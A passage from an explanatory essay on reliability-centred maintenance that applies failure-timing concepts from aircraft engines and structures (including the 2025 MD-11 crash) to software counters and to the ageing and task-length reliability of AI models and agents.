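| 21,043 | The UPS aircraft crashes |
| 28,000 | Special detailed inspection due on the part of the wing that holds the bolt |
| 29,260 | Revised threshold for the lugs |

The crashed aircraft was 1,143 cycles past the original threshold and more than 8,000 short of the new one. (The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* gives the new threshold as 29,200, a difference that does not affect the comparison.) Under the original schedule, mechanics would have examined the lugs closely before the crash. Whether they would have found anything depends on when the cracks began, which neither the preliminary report nor the January update establishes.

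Even the original threshold of 19,900 cycles was far too late for other aircraft. AVweb's *Guest Post*, by the safety engineer Teresa Konopka, lists five ring fractures between 2002 and 2009, at 6,058, 8,515, 8,663, 11,172 and 13,650 cycles. Boeing supported its application with a fatigue-life calculation from the aircraft's certification, although operators had already supplied evidence of these fractures in service.

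UPS also required a general and a detailed visual inspection of the aircraft's rear mount every 72 months. Its contractor last did both on October 28, 2021, so the next were not due until October 2027. Boeing had told the FAA in 2007 that the two kinds of inspection alternated, each on a 60-month cycle, so a trained mechanic would look at the mount every 30 months. On that schedule, a mechanic would have looked again in about April 2024. On October 18, 2025, 17 days before the crash, mechanics completed a scheduled lubrication of the pylon bearings, but that task was not an inspection for a broken ring.

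The bearings sit deep inside the mount, and *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) reports that problems are hard to spot without removing the engine. The contractor said that UPS had asked its mechanics to check for corrosion but not for signs of bearing failure. UPS replied that Boeing had put an improved inspection in the maintenance manual but never added it to the approved maintenance schedule, which would have made it compulsory. Whoever was at fault, mechanics had no explicit instruction to look for signs of bearing failure.

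### A warning that engineers judged harmless

A better schedule would have required Boeing to see the broken rings as dangerous, but Boeing did not. In the first known case, in 2002, the ring had split and one lug was bent, leaving a gap of 0.032 inch between the tops of the lugs. In September 2007 a maintenance company found the cracked lug at 6,058 cycles. Boeing's internal safety board concluded that this was "not a safety issue", reasoning that a lug crack would hardly grow and that, if one lug did fail, the other would hold the engine.

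In effect, Boeing was treating the P-F interval as very long or endless. Its second argument relied on the two lugs failing independently, but the same broken ring could damage both, in which case the second lug would offer little protection. NTSB metallurgists found fatigue cracks in both lugs of the crashed aircraft.

Boeing redesigned the bearing to remove the groove and recommended the new version to airlines in 2008. But it did so in a service letter, which manufacturers typically use for non-urgent information, and the letter did not mention the cracked lug. When Boeing updated the letter in 2011, it again left out the lug damage and still allowed airlines to fit the old design as a replacement. UPS reviewed both letters and decided it needed to do nothing more. Its managers told the hearing they would have been more concerned if they had known about the lugs.

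No organisation had the full set of cases. Of the ten earlier fractures, operators reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, including two reported to both. One was reported to neither. AVweb's hearing report, *NTSB* (2026), adds that inconsistent part names and codes make it harder to search the FAA's defect reports for trends. An FAA manager testified that Boeing submits about 4,000 reports a year under its safety agreement with the agency, and that 50 to 100 of these lead to mandatory action. At that rate, at least 97 percent do not, so a reviewer who judged each report alone would usually be right to expect no mandatory action from it.

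After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken rings on three. Inspectors also found one on a DC-10, an older aircraft with a similar mount. None of these four aircraft had lost an engine, and neither had those in the ten earlier cases. This suggests that mechanics often have time to find a broken ring before the engine comes off. These cases do not show how much time, because nobody knows when each ring broke, and inspectors are most likely to find the rings that take a long time to cause a disaster.

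UPS retired its MD-11s, but FedEx began flying its own again in May 2026, after the FAA approved a plan that combines more frequent inspections with new bearings, which mechanics will replace every 4,000 cycles. That replacement interval is an age limit on a single part whose failure is dangerous, and it is about two-thirds of the lowest figure in Konopka's list. Earlier inspections might have been enough if engineers had known the P-F interval, but the new plan does not depend entirely on finding a broken ring in time.

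### Checking what inspectors find against what fails

Boeing's engineers saw a dangerous sign and judged it harmless. Inspectors can also reject parts that would have kept working, and a 1959 dispute over two piston engines involved both mistakes. Nowlan and Heap recount that when inspectors took apart engines at their overhaul limits, they approved the parts of the failure-prone Wright R-3350 and rejected those of the Pratt & Whitney R-2800. Even so, the R-2800's limit rose to 3,300 hours, compared with 1,300 for the R-3350.

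The choice of engines helps to explain the first mistake. Inspectors saw only R-3350s that had survived to 1,300 hours. If a weak part had destroyed most of the others by then, that part would be sound in nearly every engine they inspected, and a careful inspector could honestly report that the parts were in excellent condition. To learn why R-3350s failed, inspectors would have had to examine the failed engines.

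The second mistake came from treating visible wear as a sign of coming failure. Wear counts as a potential failure only if worn parts go on to fail more often than unworn ones, and the appearance of the part can't settle that. Suppose two workshops each inspect 100 units and condemn 20 of them, but the owner leaves all 100 in service. Ten units from each workshop fail in the following year:

| | Failures among 20 condemned units | Failures among 80 approved units |
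| --- | --- | --- |
| First workshop | 8 (40%) | 2 (2.5%) |
| Second workshop | 2 (10%) | 8 (10%) |

Each workshop could show 20 worn parts to justify its decisions. But a unit the first workshop condemned is 16 times as likely to fail as one it approved, while the second workshop's choices were no better than random. The owner can tell the two workshops apart only by tracking what happens to the units.

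Owners rarely have such figures because mechanics replace whatever the inspector condemns. If no failure follows, the inspector takes this as proof that the replacement worked, and nobody learns whether it was needed. United avoided this problem by leaving components in service beyond their old limits, which was acceptable because the airplane would still be safe if one failed. An airline can't do the same with an engine mount or a rotor gearbox.

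It can still check what the last inspection before each failure found. If units keep failing soon after passing, inspectors are looking for the wrong thing or inspecting too seldom. The manufacturer can also run rejected parts on a test rig until they break, or cut them open to see whether the damage was progressing toward failure. The Norwegian investigators found that few planet gears of the type that failed in 2016 had reached their intended service life, because mechanics had rejected them at overhauls or after unplanned gearbox removals. Airbus Helicopters had not routinely examined the rejected gears.

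## What maintenance engineers do when there is no warning

Nobody can tell from a circuit board's age or condition when a power surge will destroy it. Engineers can't predict the date of a failure like this, so they try to limit the harm. RCM reflects this by having them consider the consequences of a failure before any task that might prevent it.

### Sorting failures by their consequences

Nowlan and Heap's decision diagram starts with three yes-or-no questions about each functional failure. Would the crew notice it during their normal duties? Could it directly endanger the airplane or the people aboard? Would it disrupt flights? The answers put the failure in one of four categories:

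| Category | Example | What a task must achieve | If no task achieves it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Turbine blades break off and may pierce the engine case | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level | Redesign |
| Operational | A fault delays or cancels a flight | Cost less than the repairs and disruption it prevents | Run to failure, or redesign if the losses are large |
| Non-operational | One of several navigation units stops working | Cost less than the repairs it prevents | Run to failure, or redesign if repairs are very expensive |
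| Hidden | One of two shafts controlling an elevator breaks while the other still works | Keep the function available often enough | Test regularly for the failure |

The safety category covers only failures that could do harm by themselves before the planned end of the flight. Losing thrust in one engine does not qualify, because an airliner can finish its flight on the others, but broken engine blades do, because they may hit something vital. Nowlan and Heap also include every engine fire, since no extinguisher is certain to put one out.

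A maintenance task has to be applicable and effective. It is *applicable* if it suits the way the item fails, as an age limit suits a part that wears out. It is *effective* if it achieves what the category requires. An age limit that prevented a quarter of failures might save money on a pump, but it would not be effective against a failure that could crash an airplane.

The analyst considers on-condition inspection first, because it lets each unit run almost until it fails. The second option is to overhaul the unit at an age limit, and the third is to discard it at an age limit. If no single task can control a safety failure, the analyst also tries a combination of tasks.

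Planners often lack the information to answer these questions for a new airplane, so Nowlan and Heap supply default answers. If planners are unsure whether a failure is dangerous, they treat it as dangerous. If they are unsure whether the crew would notice it, they usually treat it as hidden. If they doubt that an inspection will work, they assume it will and schedule it often, but they reject overhauls until service records support them. An airline's first programme for a new type therefore consists mostly of inspections, tests for hidden failures, and a few age limits on parts whose failure would be dangerous.

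### When no task works

If a failure threatens safety and no maintenance task reduces the risk enough, Nowlan and Heap require a redesign. Until the new part is ready, the airline may have to restrict how it uses the airplane or stop flying it. The acceptable risk depends on the aircraft. For an airliner, a dangerous failure must be extremely improbable, but people also fly single-engine airplanes, in which any engine failure forces an immediate landing.

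A later version of the diagram, in the online building design and operations guide WBDG, is less strict. It gives the same three options whether a failure threatens safety or only costs money: redesign the system, accept the risk, or install redundancy. An owner following it could accept a danger that Nowlan and Heap would require an airline to remove. The guide also says owners must ensure safety "at any cost", which is hard to reconcile with accepting the risk.

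Redesign takes months or years, and the first attempt may not work. In one case, compressor disks in a tail-mounted jet engine were breaking at very low ages, and mechanics could not inspect them for signs of failure. The stress on a disk was highest when the pilot first applied takeoff thrust, and it fell as the disk warmed up. So the airline had pilots hold the airplane on the runway with the brakes and apply full thrust before starting the takeoff. Several disks broke during this procedure and caused expensive damage, but a disk that survived it was unlikely to break in flight. The procedure gave no warning of which disk would fail, but it made a failure more likely to happen on the ground, where it would not cause a crash.

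Most items need no such precautions. An airliner has tens of thousands of items that mechanics leave alone until they fail. Nowlan and Heap allow this if the crew will notice the failure and the failure does not directly affect safety. They prefer to do nothing even when a preventive task would cost about as much as the repairs, because the task might disturb equipment that is working well. On United's Boeing 747s in 1975, scheduled tasks took just under 10 percent of all maintenance hours, and mechanics spent the rest correcting faults.

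### Two items in place of one

An airline can often let an item fail safely because a second item does the same job. Nowlan and Heap write that redundancy can turn nearly all safety consequences into economic ones. Suppose that an airplane has two items, each with a .01 chance of failing during a flight. If both work at takeoff and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is

.01 × .01 = .0001

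or once in 10,000 flights. With three such items, the chance of losing them all is one in a million. Nowlan and Heap describe .01 as a very high failure rate, so even poor components can make a reliable system.

If one item has already failed at takeoff and nobody knows, the airplane loses the function whenever the other item fails. That happens on one flight in 100, which makes the loss 100 times more likely than if both items were working at takeoff. The pilots would notice nothing different until the second item failed.

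Repair rules keep the risk closer to the lower figure. If one item has failed and losing a second would be dangerous, mechanics must repair the first before the airplane flies again. If it would take two more failures to create danger, the repair can wait for a convenient time and place. These rules work only if someone knows about the first failure. Designers can add an instrument that shows it to the crew, or mechanics can test for it.

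### Testing for hidden failures

A test for a hidden failure finds items that have already failed. Before every flight, for example, someone tests the system that warns of an engine fire. Mechanics also check emergency smoke goggles for loose lenses and damaged face seals, which the crew might otherwise discover only in a smoke-filled cockpit.

To choose how often to test, Nowlan and Heap assume a constant failure rate, which they consider a cautious assumption if the item does not wear out. Take an item that fails 0.5 times per 1,000 hours and that mechanics test every 500 hours. The chance that it survives from one test to the next is e^(−0.25), or .78. Its availability, the chance that it would work if needed, therefore falls from 1.00 just after a test to .78 just before the next. The average is about

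(1.00 + .78) / 2 = .89

This calculation treats the decline as a straight line. For a failure rate λ and a test interval *T*, the exact average is (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), which gives slightly less, .885. More frequent tests raise it:

| Time between tests | Still working at the next test | Average availability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 hours | 77.9% | 88.5% |
| 200 hours | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| 100 hours | 95.1% | 97.5% |
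| 40 hours | 98.0% | 99.0% |

Nowlan and Heap report that planners often aim for 95 percent availability of a backup when losing both it and the main item would not affect safety. For this backup, that means a test about every 200 hours. When losing both would affect safety, the target depends on how often the main item fails. If the main item fails on one flight in 100 and mechanics test the backup every 500 hours, the airplane loses both on about one flight in 870. Testing the backup every 40 hours reduces this to about one in 10,000.

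Nowlan and Heap say that these tests are always effective if they are frequent enough, but that is true only if the test covers the whole function. Pressing a button that lights a warning lamp shows that the lamp works, but pressing it more often won't reveal a dead sensor. Some items can't be tested before use. The explosive charge in an ejection seat works only once, so mechanics replace such devices at a fixed age and test the old ones. The results show how well charges of that age usually work, but not whether the one now in the seat will fire.

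### When one cause disables both

The figure of one in 10,000 depends on the two items failing independently. They may not if they share a power supply, a design fault or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. Reliability engineers often allow for this with a *beta factor*, β, the share of an item's failures whose cause also disables its backup. If each item fails with probability *Q*, the chance of losing both is approximately

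βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both items fail for separate reasons. With *Q* = .01, even a small β makes a large difference:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance of losing both | Compared with independent items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | .0001 | Same |
| 1% | .0002 | 2 times |
| 5% | .0006 | 6 times |
| 10% | .0011 | 11 times |

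At a β of 10 percent, adding a third item that shares the same weakness barely helps, reducing the chance of losing everything from 1.08 in 1,000 to 1.00 in 1,000. If the items failed independently, a third would reduce it from one in 10,000 to one in a million.

Common causes matter even more when the items are reliable. If each item fails on only one flight in 10,000, two independent items would fail together once in 100 million flights. If 10 percent of each item's failures come from a shared cause (a β of 10 percent), they fail together about once in 100,000 flights, or 1,000 times as often. Improving the items further would reduce both rates, but it would not remove the shared cause.

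Designers often give an aircraft structure more than one path for carrying a load, so that one part can break without the whole structure failing. In the engine mount of the MD-11 freighter that crashed at Louisville in 2025, Boeing had counted on either of two lugs to hold the engine if the other failed. But the lugs shared a bearing, and a broken ring in that bearing could damage both. The investigation was still open a year later, but the fatigue cracks in both lugs are strong evidence against treating them as independent. Removing the groove where the ring cracked dealt directly with this common cause, which strengthening the lugs would not have done.

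β is difficult to measure because it requires records of items failing together, which seldom happens. Engineers can look for shared parts, suppliers and procedures, but a low estimate may only mean that they have not recognised a common cause.

### Retiring parts long before they should fail

A turbine disk has no backup, and a broken one can throw fragments through the airplane. If inspection can't detect an approaching failure, the airline discards the disk at a *safe-life limit*, an age at which failure should still be almost impossible.

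The manufacturer sets this limit by dividing the parts' average life in tests by a factor that may be as large as 3 or 4. If disks average 45,000 flights in tests, a factor of 3 gives a limit of 15,000. Nowlan and Heap describe the factor as arbitrary. Testing long-lived parts is slow and expensive, so manufacturers usually have too few results to draw a reliable survival curve.

The protection this gives depends on how much the parts vary. If lifetimes follow a normal distribution, the share of parts that would fail before the limit is:

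| Standard deviation, as a share of average life | Limit at one-third of average life | Limit at one-quarter of average life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 4 in 1 million | 3 in 10 million |
| 20% | 4 in 10,000 | 9 in 100,000 |
| 25% | 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With a safety factor of 3, an increase in the variation of part lives from 15 to 25 percent makes an early failure almost 1,000 times more likely. A few tests may not be enough to distinguish between these two levels of variation. Nowlan and Heap expect the lives of safe-life parts to cluster closely around the average, but not every part behaves this way. The WBDG guide describes a test in which engineers ran 30 identical ball bearings to failure, and the lifetimes varied so widely that the guide rules out any useful age limit.

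The factor also has to cover differences between the test and real service. Suppose the disks in the example vary by 15 percent but last only half as long in service as in the tests, an average of 22,500 flights. The 15,000-flight limit is then two-thirds of their average life in service, and about 1.3 percent would fail before reaching it, instead of four in a million.

Safe-life limits are expensive even when they work. With a factor of 3, the airline discards most disks with about two-thirds of their life unused. That expense would be hard to justify for a part whose failure would only delay a flight, and Nowlan and Heap would set an age limit for such a part only if service records showed that it saved money.

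### Revising the first guesses

An airline has to set most of these intervals before it has flown the airplane. When Nowlan and Heap wrote, the test flights for a new airliner totalled only 1,500 to 2,000 hours, spread over five or six aircraft. Each test aircraft usually flew no more than 500 hours, which an airliner in service could reach in less than two months. Tests on this scale reveal common early faults but show very little about what happens at 10,000 hours.

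*Age exploration* is the planned collection of service data to correct the first guesses about inspection intervals. An airline starts with short intervals, examines the first units to reach them, and lengthens the intervals if it finds no deterioration. The U.S. Army Materiel Command describes the same procedure for military equipment, starting during testing, before troops receive it.

Parts inside the General Electric CF6-6 engine on the DC-10 could at first run for 1,500 hours without an inspection. To raise that limit, the airline had to show the regulator two sets of parts in good condition. Both sets could have run for 1,000 to 1,500 hours, or one could have run for as few as 500. When an engine came into the workshop with a fault in one section, mechanics examined the sound parts in the others, so they did not have to remove working engines.

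Mechanics have no such opportunities with an airplane's structure, because they can't send a wing to the workshop and fit a spare. Airlines therefore inspect the oldest airplanes first. If these have begun to crack or corrode, airlines can act before the younger ones reach the same age.

This works because fleets grow slowly. United had 20 Boeing 727s after a year and took six years to reach 150. If a part begins to wear out at a certain age, only a few units will be near that age when the first ones fail. An airline that bought 150 identical airplanes on the same day would have much less time to react.

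Age exploration can also justify a task that the original maintenance programme left out. United found that the 727's generator was no more likely to fail as it aged until about 2,000 hours, when its bearings began to fail. A failed bearing usually destroyed the generator, which cost about $2,500 to replace, while a new bearing cost $50. Replacing the bearings every 4,000 hours was therefore worthwhile, but planners could not have known this when the airplane entered service.

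Sometimes the first useful data come from a dangerous failure. A year after United began flying the Pratt & Whitney JT4 engine, two engines failed dangerously within three months because of wear in the third-stage turbine blades. Mechanics began checking for loose blades and removed many more engines as a result, but no others failed in service from this cause. A redesigned blade eventually solved the problem, and United stopped the inspections about three years after the two failures.

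### Resnikoff's conundrum

Age exploration works best for failures that an airline can tolerate. Planners most need data on critical failures, those that threaten safety, but a good maintenance programme prevents those failures and so prevents anyone from collecting the data. The mathematician Howard Resnikoff described this problem, now called Resnikoff's conundrum, in *Mathematical Aspects of Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, his 1978 companion to Nowlan and Heap's book.

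A long record without failures is weaker evidence than it seems. If a fleet flies *H* hours without a particular failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*H* per hour, at 95 percent confidence. United's full fleet of 727s flew more than 400,000 hours a year. After ten years without the failure, the airline could not rule out a rate of one in 1.3 million hours, or about one every three years. Showing that the rate was below one in 10 million hours would take 30 million hours without the failure, or roughly 75 years of flying. Airlines can shorten this by pooling their records, but only if they report what they find. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator had received all the reports of broken bearing rings on the MD-11.

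The usual reply is that planners can learn about critical failures without waiting for them. They can test parts, study minor failures and early signs of damage, and make cautious assumptions about what remains unknown. Reliabilityweb's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance and Enterprise Asset Management Systems (EAM)* adds manufacturers' data, results from tests for hidden failures, and the knowledge of operators and mechanics. Its author estimates from experience that when most companies start a reliability programme, about 30 percent of their information is hard data and 70 percent is knowledge and experience.

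This reply is strongest when a dangerous failure develops from a harmless condition that inspectors can count. On the CF6-6 engine, failures in service did not increase with age, but mechanics removed older engines more often for early signs of trouble. United could therefore see that parts of the engine were deteriorating without letting the engines fail, but inspectors can't collect such data on a failure that gives no sign.

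Minor failures are also useful only if engineers understand how they relate to the serious failure. Bearing rings had broken on MD-11s before the Louisville crash, but those breaks were consistent with either a harmless fault or one that occasionally caused an engine to detach.

Tests can miss stresses that occur only in service, and staff mostly know about failures they have already seen. Maintenance records may not show what mechanics actually did. The Reliabilityweb article describes a British utility whose records showed that workers had completed all their scheduled tasks, when they had done about a quarter. They were skipping tasks they considered useless or harmful. Anyone using those records to judge the schedule would have credited it with results the workers achieved by skipping most of it.

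The cautious defaults have a weakness too. When planners are unsure whether an inspection can detect a coming failure, Nowlan and Heap tell them to include it and repeat it often. The only drawback they list is that the inspection may waste money. But if the failure is dangerous and gives no detectable sign, the inspection provides no protection, and planners who rely on it may put off a redesign. It would be safer to assume that the inspection does not work until someone has shown that it does. Nowlan and Heap expect engineers to determine whether it works from the design and materials before the airplane enters service, so the default should seldom be needed.

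Defaults also apply only to failures that somebody has thought of. In December 1965, United's engineers forecast how the failure rate of one Pratt & Whitney jet engine would fall as they removed its known faults. The forecast was reasonably good until 1968, when a new type of failure became common. The engineers took nearly three years to correct it. Nowlan and Heap expect such surprises in any new equipment. They plan an emergency inspection and a redesign after the first serious failure, and accept that this failure may happen in flight.

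## What age and wear-out mean for software and AI systems

A copy of a program is the same after ten years of use as on the first day. So are the *weights* of a finished AI model, the numbers set during training that determine its answers. Code and weights don't wear out like a bearing, though the computer running them may. They can still fail more often over time because the conditions around them change.

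Anyone who reports a failure rate for software therefore has to say which time they mean. United counted an engine's age from its last workshop visit. Software and AI systems have at least three possible clocks, and a system can be old on one and new on another:

| Clock | What changes as it runs | What sets it back to zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time since restart | Numbers the program stores while it runs | Switching it off and on |
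| Time since training or release | The world in which people use the model | Retraining on recent data |
| Progress through a task | The work done so far, including any mistakes | Starting the task again |

Restarting a computer can reset a counter that is about to overflow, but updating a model's out-of-date information takes a separate step, such as retraining, which doesn't affect the counter.

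### Time since restart

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traced the failure to a timing error that grew with every hour the battery ran.

The Patriot's computer counted the time since startup in tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted this count to seconds, but it could hold the result to only 24 binary digits, so the converted time was slightly wrong. The error grew in proportion to the running time. It also shifted the *range gate*, the area of sky in which the radar looked for the missile:

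| Hours since restart | Timing error | Shift in the range gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.003 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.03 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.07 seconds | 137 metres |
| 48 | 0.16 seconds | 330 metres |
| 100 | 0.34 seconds | 687 metres |

The system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times as far.

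A Patriot battery could track a Scud an hour after a restart but not after a day. This is wear-out by RCM's definition, although no part had worn. It was also a hidden failure, because the crew would notice nothing until a missile arrived.

An age limit would have controlled the shift. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 55 metres and taken the battery out of service for at most 0.3 percent of the time.

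The Army had the information it needed to set a limit. On February 11 it received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours, which implies a 50 percent shift after 20 hours. Officials didn't make that calculation, because they assumed nobody ran a battery that long. Their warning to users on February 21 mentioned "very long run times" but gave no number. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

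Inspection could also have caught the drift. The Israelis found it with external data recorders, which US commanders had decided not to use because they feared shutting the system down. But the timing error grew at the same rate in every battery running this software, so a crew could tell when to restart just from how many hours the system had been running. Mechanics can't do that with tires or bearings, because each one wears at a different rate.

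The Boeing 787 had a similar fault, which Boeing found in laboratory testing. According to the FAA's directive in the Federal Register (2015), a software counter in each generator control unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit would shut down into a safe mode. The directive doesn't describe the counter, but one that counts hundredths of a second and holds values up to 2³¹ would overflow after 248.6 days.

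The airplane has four main units of this kind. If mechanics had switched them all on at the same time, all four would stop at once, and the airplane would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. Having four generators normally protects the airplane against the loss of one, but it would not help here because all four shared the same cause of failure.

The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the power at least every 120 days, at an estimated cost of $85 per airplane each time. This is a safe-life limit set at slightly less than half the age of failure. The margin can be narrower than for turbine disks, whose lives vary, because a counter overflows at the same number every time. An airline could miss one shutdown and still do the next at 240 days, before the overflow.

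Other faults of this kind followed. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016) required airlines to restart the 787's power repeatedly because all three flight control modules might reset at once after 22 days of continuous power. A 2020 directive of the same title also required repeated restarts, because after 51 days the airplane might lose the function that checks whether flight data are out of date. If a network switch also failed, both pilots could see false altitude or airspeed readings with no alert.

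Restarting the generator units was a temporary measure. The FAA's 2018 directive replaced the restarts with new software that removed the cause of the problem, as redesign does in RCM.

Extensive testing can miss faults like these. If 1,000 airplanes each ran for 100 days between shutdowns, they would accumulate 274 years of operation without revealing a counter that overflows at 248 days. Finding the fault requires running at least one unit past that age or spotting the counter in the code. The Patriot's designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours at each location, and the Army reported an endurance test only after the war. The software that runs an AI model can contain the same kind of fault, however good the model is.

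### Time since release

A language model trained in 2024 may still name a minister who left office in 2025 as the current one. That answer was correct when the model was trained and became wrong without any change to the model's weights.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues studied this kind of ageing in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), before large language models came into wide use. They defined a model's age as the time since its last training on then-current data. They paired each of 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices with four standard kinds of model, from linear regression to a simple neural network. They included only pairs that predicted well at first and only data without abrupt changes.

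The researchers then simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, a model learned from a year of data ending on a random date *t*, and they tested it on data from *d* days later. They measured its relative error,

MSE(t + d) / MSE(t)

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. A value of 2 means that this error has doubled since training.

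Quality declined with age in 91 percent of the 128 combinations. The error rose gradually in some and stayed low for a long time before rising abruptly in others. One neural network predicted the weather accurately for a year before it began to fail, while a linear model stayed accurate on the same data. Some models' typical error stayed fairly steady, but the gap between their better and worse results widened. Other errors rose and fell with the seasons, so an old model could become accurate again without repair.

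The 91 percent isn't comparable to United's 89 percent, though it may look like the reverse. United separated gradual rises in the chance of failure from marked ones, while Vela and colleagues count gradual declines too and don't give a minimum size for a decline.

They also argue that changes in the data cannot by themselves explain ageing, because the same changes may make one model fail but not another. This is a good reason to test each model separately. But a fixed model gives the same prediction for the same input, so its expected error can change only if the inputs or the right answers change. The choice of model determines how much that change increases the error.

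Retraining is the obvious remedy, but like an overhaul it can introduce faults. Vela and colleagues warn that retraining can make a model lose things it learned earlier, and that automatic retraining needs constant access to recent correct answers. They recommend measuring a model's error as often as possible instead of assuming it will stay accurate.

Newer studies show that the performance of large language models also depends on time. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate small language model on web text from each year, then tested every model on text from every year. The models predicted text best when it came from a year close to their training data, and did worse as the gap grew, especially when the test text was newer than the training text.

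The same researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated questions. Both were worse at predicting citations for newer scientific papers than for older ones, but better at answering questions about newer news articles. All of this material predates GPT-5.6, so the results show how performance varies with the date of the material, not how the model aged after release. A single average score would hide both trends.

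Test results also become less useful as they age. Thomas and colleagues used the scores of 19 other models on 12 datasets to predict how each model would do on later material. Older scores tended to produce larger prediction errors. Using only the latest year's score reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging the scores from all the earlier years.

Some of what looks like ageing in a model is already present when it is released. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line from older to newer medical guidelines, with no sharp drop at the *knowledge cutoff*, the date when a model's training data are supposed to end. A likely reason is that people have had less time to write about newer guidelines, so the training data contain fewer examples of them.

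*LibEvoBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming when it tested models on successive versions of software libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. Scores stayed flat for the parts of a library that did not change but fell for the parts that did. Among models whose cutoff lay within the period tested, scores on the changing parts fell by 4.8 points before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. A developer who asks for code for a recent version can therefore get worse results even if that version came out before the cutoff.

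It also isn't always clear when to start counting a model's age. Developers train a model in several phases, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that one model can have several partial training-data cutoffs. The cutoff dates developers declare can differ by months or even years from those found in tests.

The wording of a test can also change the result. *Test of Time* (2025) used language models to write questions from scientific papers and found no decline in scores after the training cutoff in eight leading models. When the same papers were turned into fill-in-the-blank questions, scores did fall. Rephrasing programming problems with a language model also removed a decline that earlier researchers had reported. A fall in scores after the cutoff therefore does not by itself show that a model has become less useful.

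These results don't support a standard retirement age for language models. A model may be out of date for one job and adequate for another, so its owner would learn more from testing it on recent examples of the job than from knowing its age.

### Progress through a task

An *AI agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools such as a code editor. A mistake at any step may spoil the result, so we can ask whether the chance of failure changes as the agent gets further into the work.

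Most of the evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve for each agent that relates success to task length (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The agent's *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate. If *T* is the 50 percent time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

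S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success, as would happen if the task had many equally risky steps and the agent had to get every one right. Ord measures task length in human working time, so a task that takes a person an hour counts as an hour even if the agent finishes in five minutes.

Ord presented a constant failure rate as a simple starting assumption that fitted METR's data reasonably well. It implies that the 80 percent time horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, METR estimated an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noisy data.

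In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a *Weibull distribution* to METR's data. This adds a shape parameter, *k*, to the formula:

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/T)^k)

The hazard rate stays constant during the task if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is above 1, and falls if *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model. Ord gives a typical value of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

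The table shows what this means for workers who all succeed half the time on one-hour tasks:

| Length of task | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | Humans (*k* = 0.37) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

On four-hour tasks, an agent with *k* = 0.6 succeeds more than three times as often as the constant-hazard model predicts. It does worse than predicted on tasks shorter than an hour, because all the curves pass through 50 percent success at one hour.

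The difference is greatest where users need high reliability. An agent with a one-hour horizon could do tasks of up to 52 seconds with 99 percent success if its hazard were constant, but only tasks of up to about 3 seconds if *k* were 0.6. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, according to Ord, but it predicts a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long. He concludes that nobody knows these horizons with any confidence.

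### Easy and hard tasks on one curve

METR's curve compares different tasks rather than following an agent through one task and recording when things go wrong. If long tasks vary in difficulty, the curve can appear to show a falling hazard even when the hazard is constant within every task, just as a mixture of good and bad units can produce a falling failure rate. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

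Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if tasks may differ in difficulty, a fitted *k* of 0.6 means only that the hazard within each task has a shape of 0.6 or more. The hazard could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and mixed difficulty, the usual method gave a *k* of 0.53.

Running an agent on each task more than once can help separate these possibilities. Suppose an agent's chance of success on a task is e^(−ZH(t)), where Z is the task's difficulty and H(t) is the risk that builds up over its length t. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is e^(−2ZH(t)), so requiring both runs to succeed doubles the risk. If the hazard is constant, doubling the task's length does the same. The share of one-hour tasks on which both runs succeed should then equal the share of two-hour tasks on which a single run succeeds. More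 generally, if H(t) is proportional to t^k, the matching length is 2^(1/k) hours.

The next table applies this to an agent whose overall curve has *k* = 0.6 and a one-hour horizon. It would look the same in a study that ran each task once, whichever row was true:

| What happens within each task | One-hour tasks on which both runs succeed |
| --- | --- |
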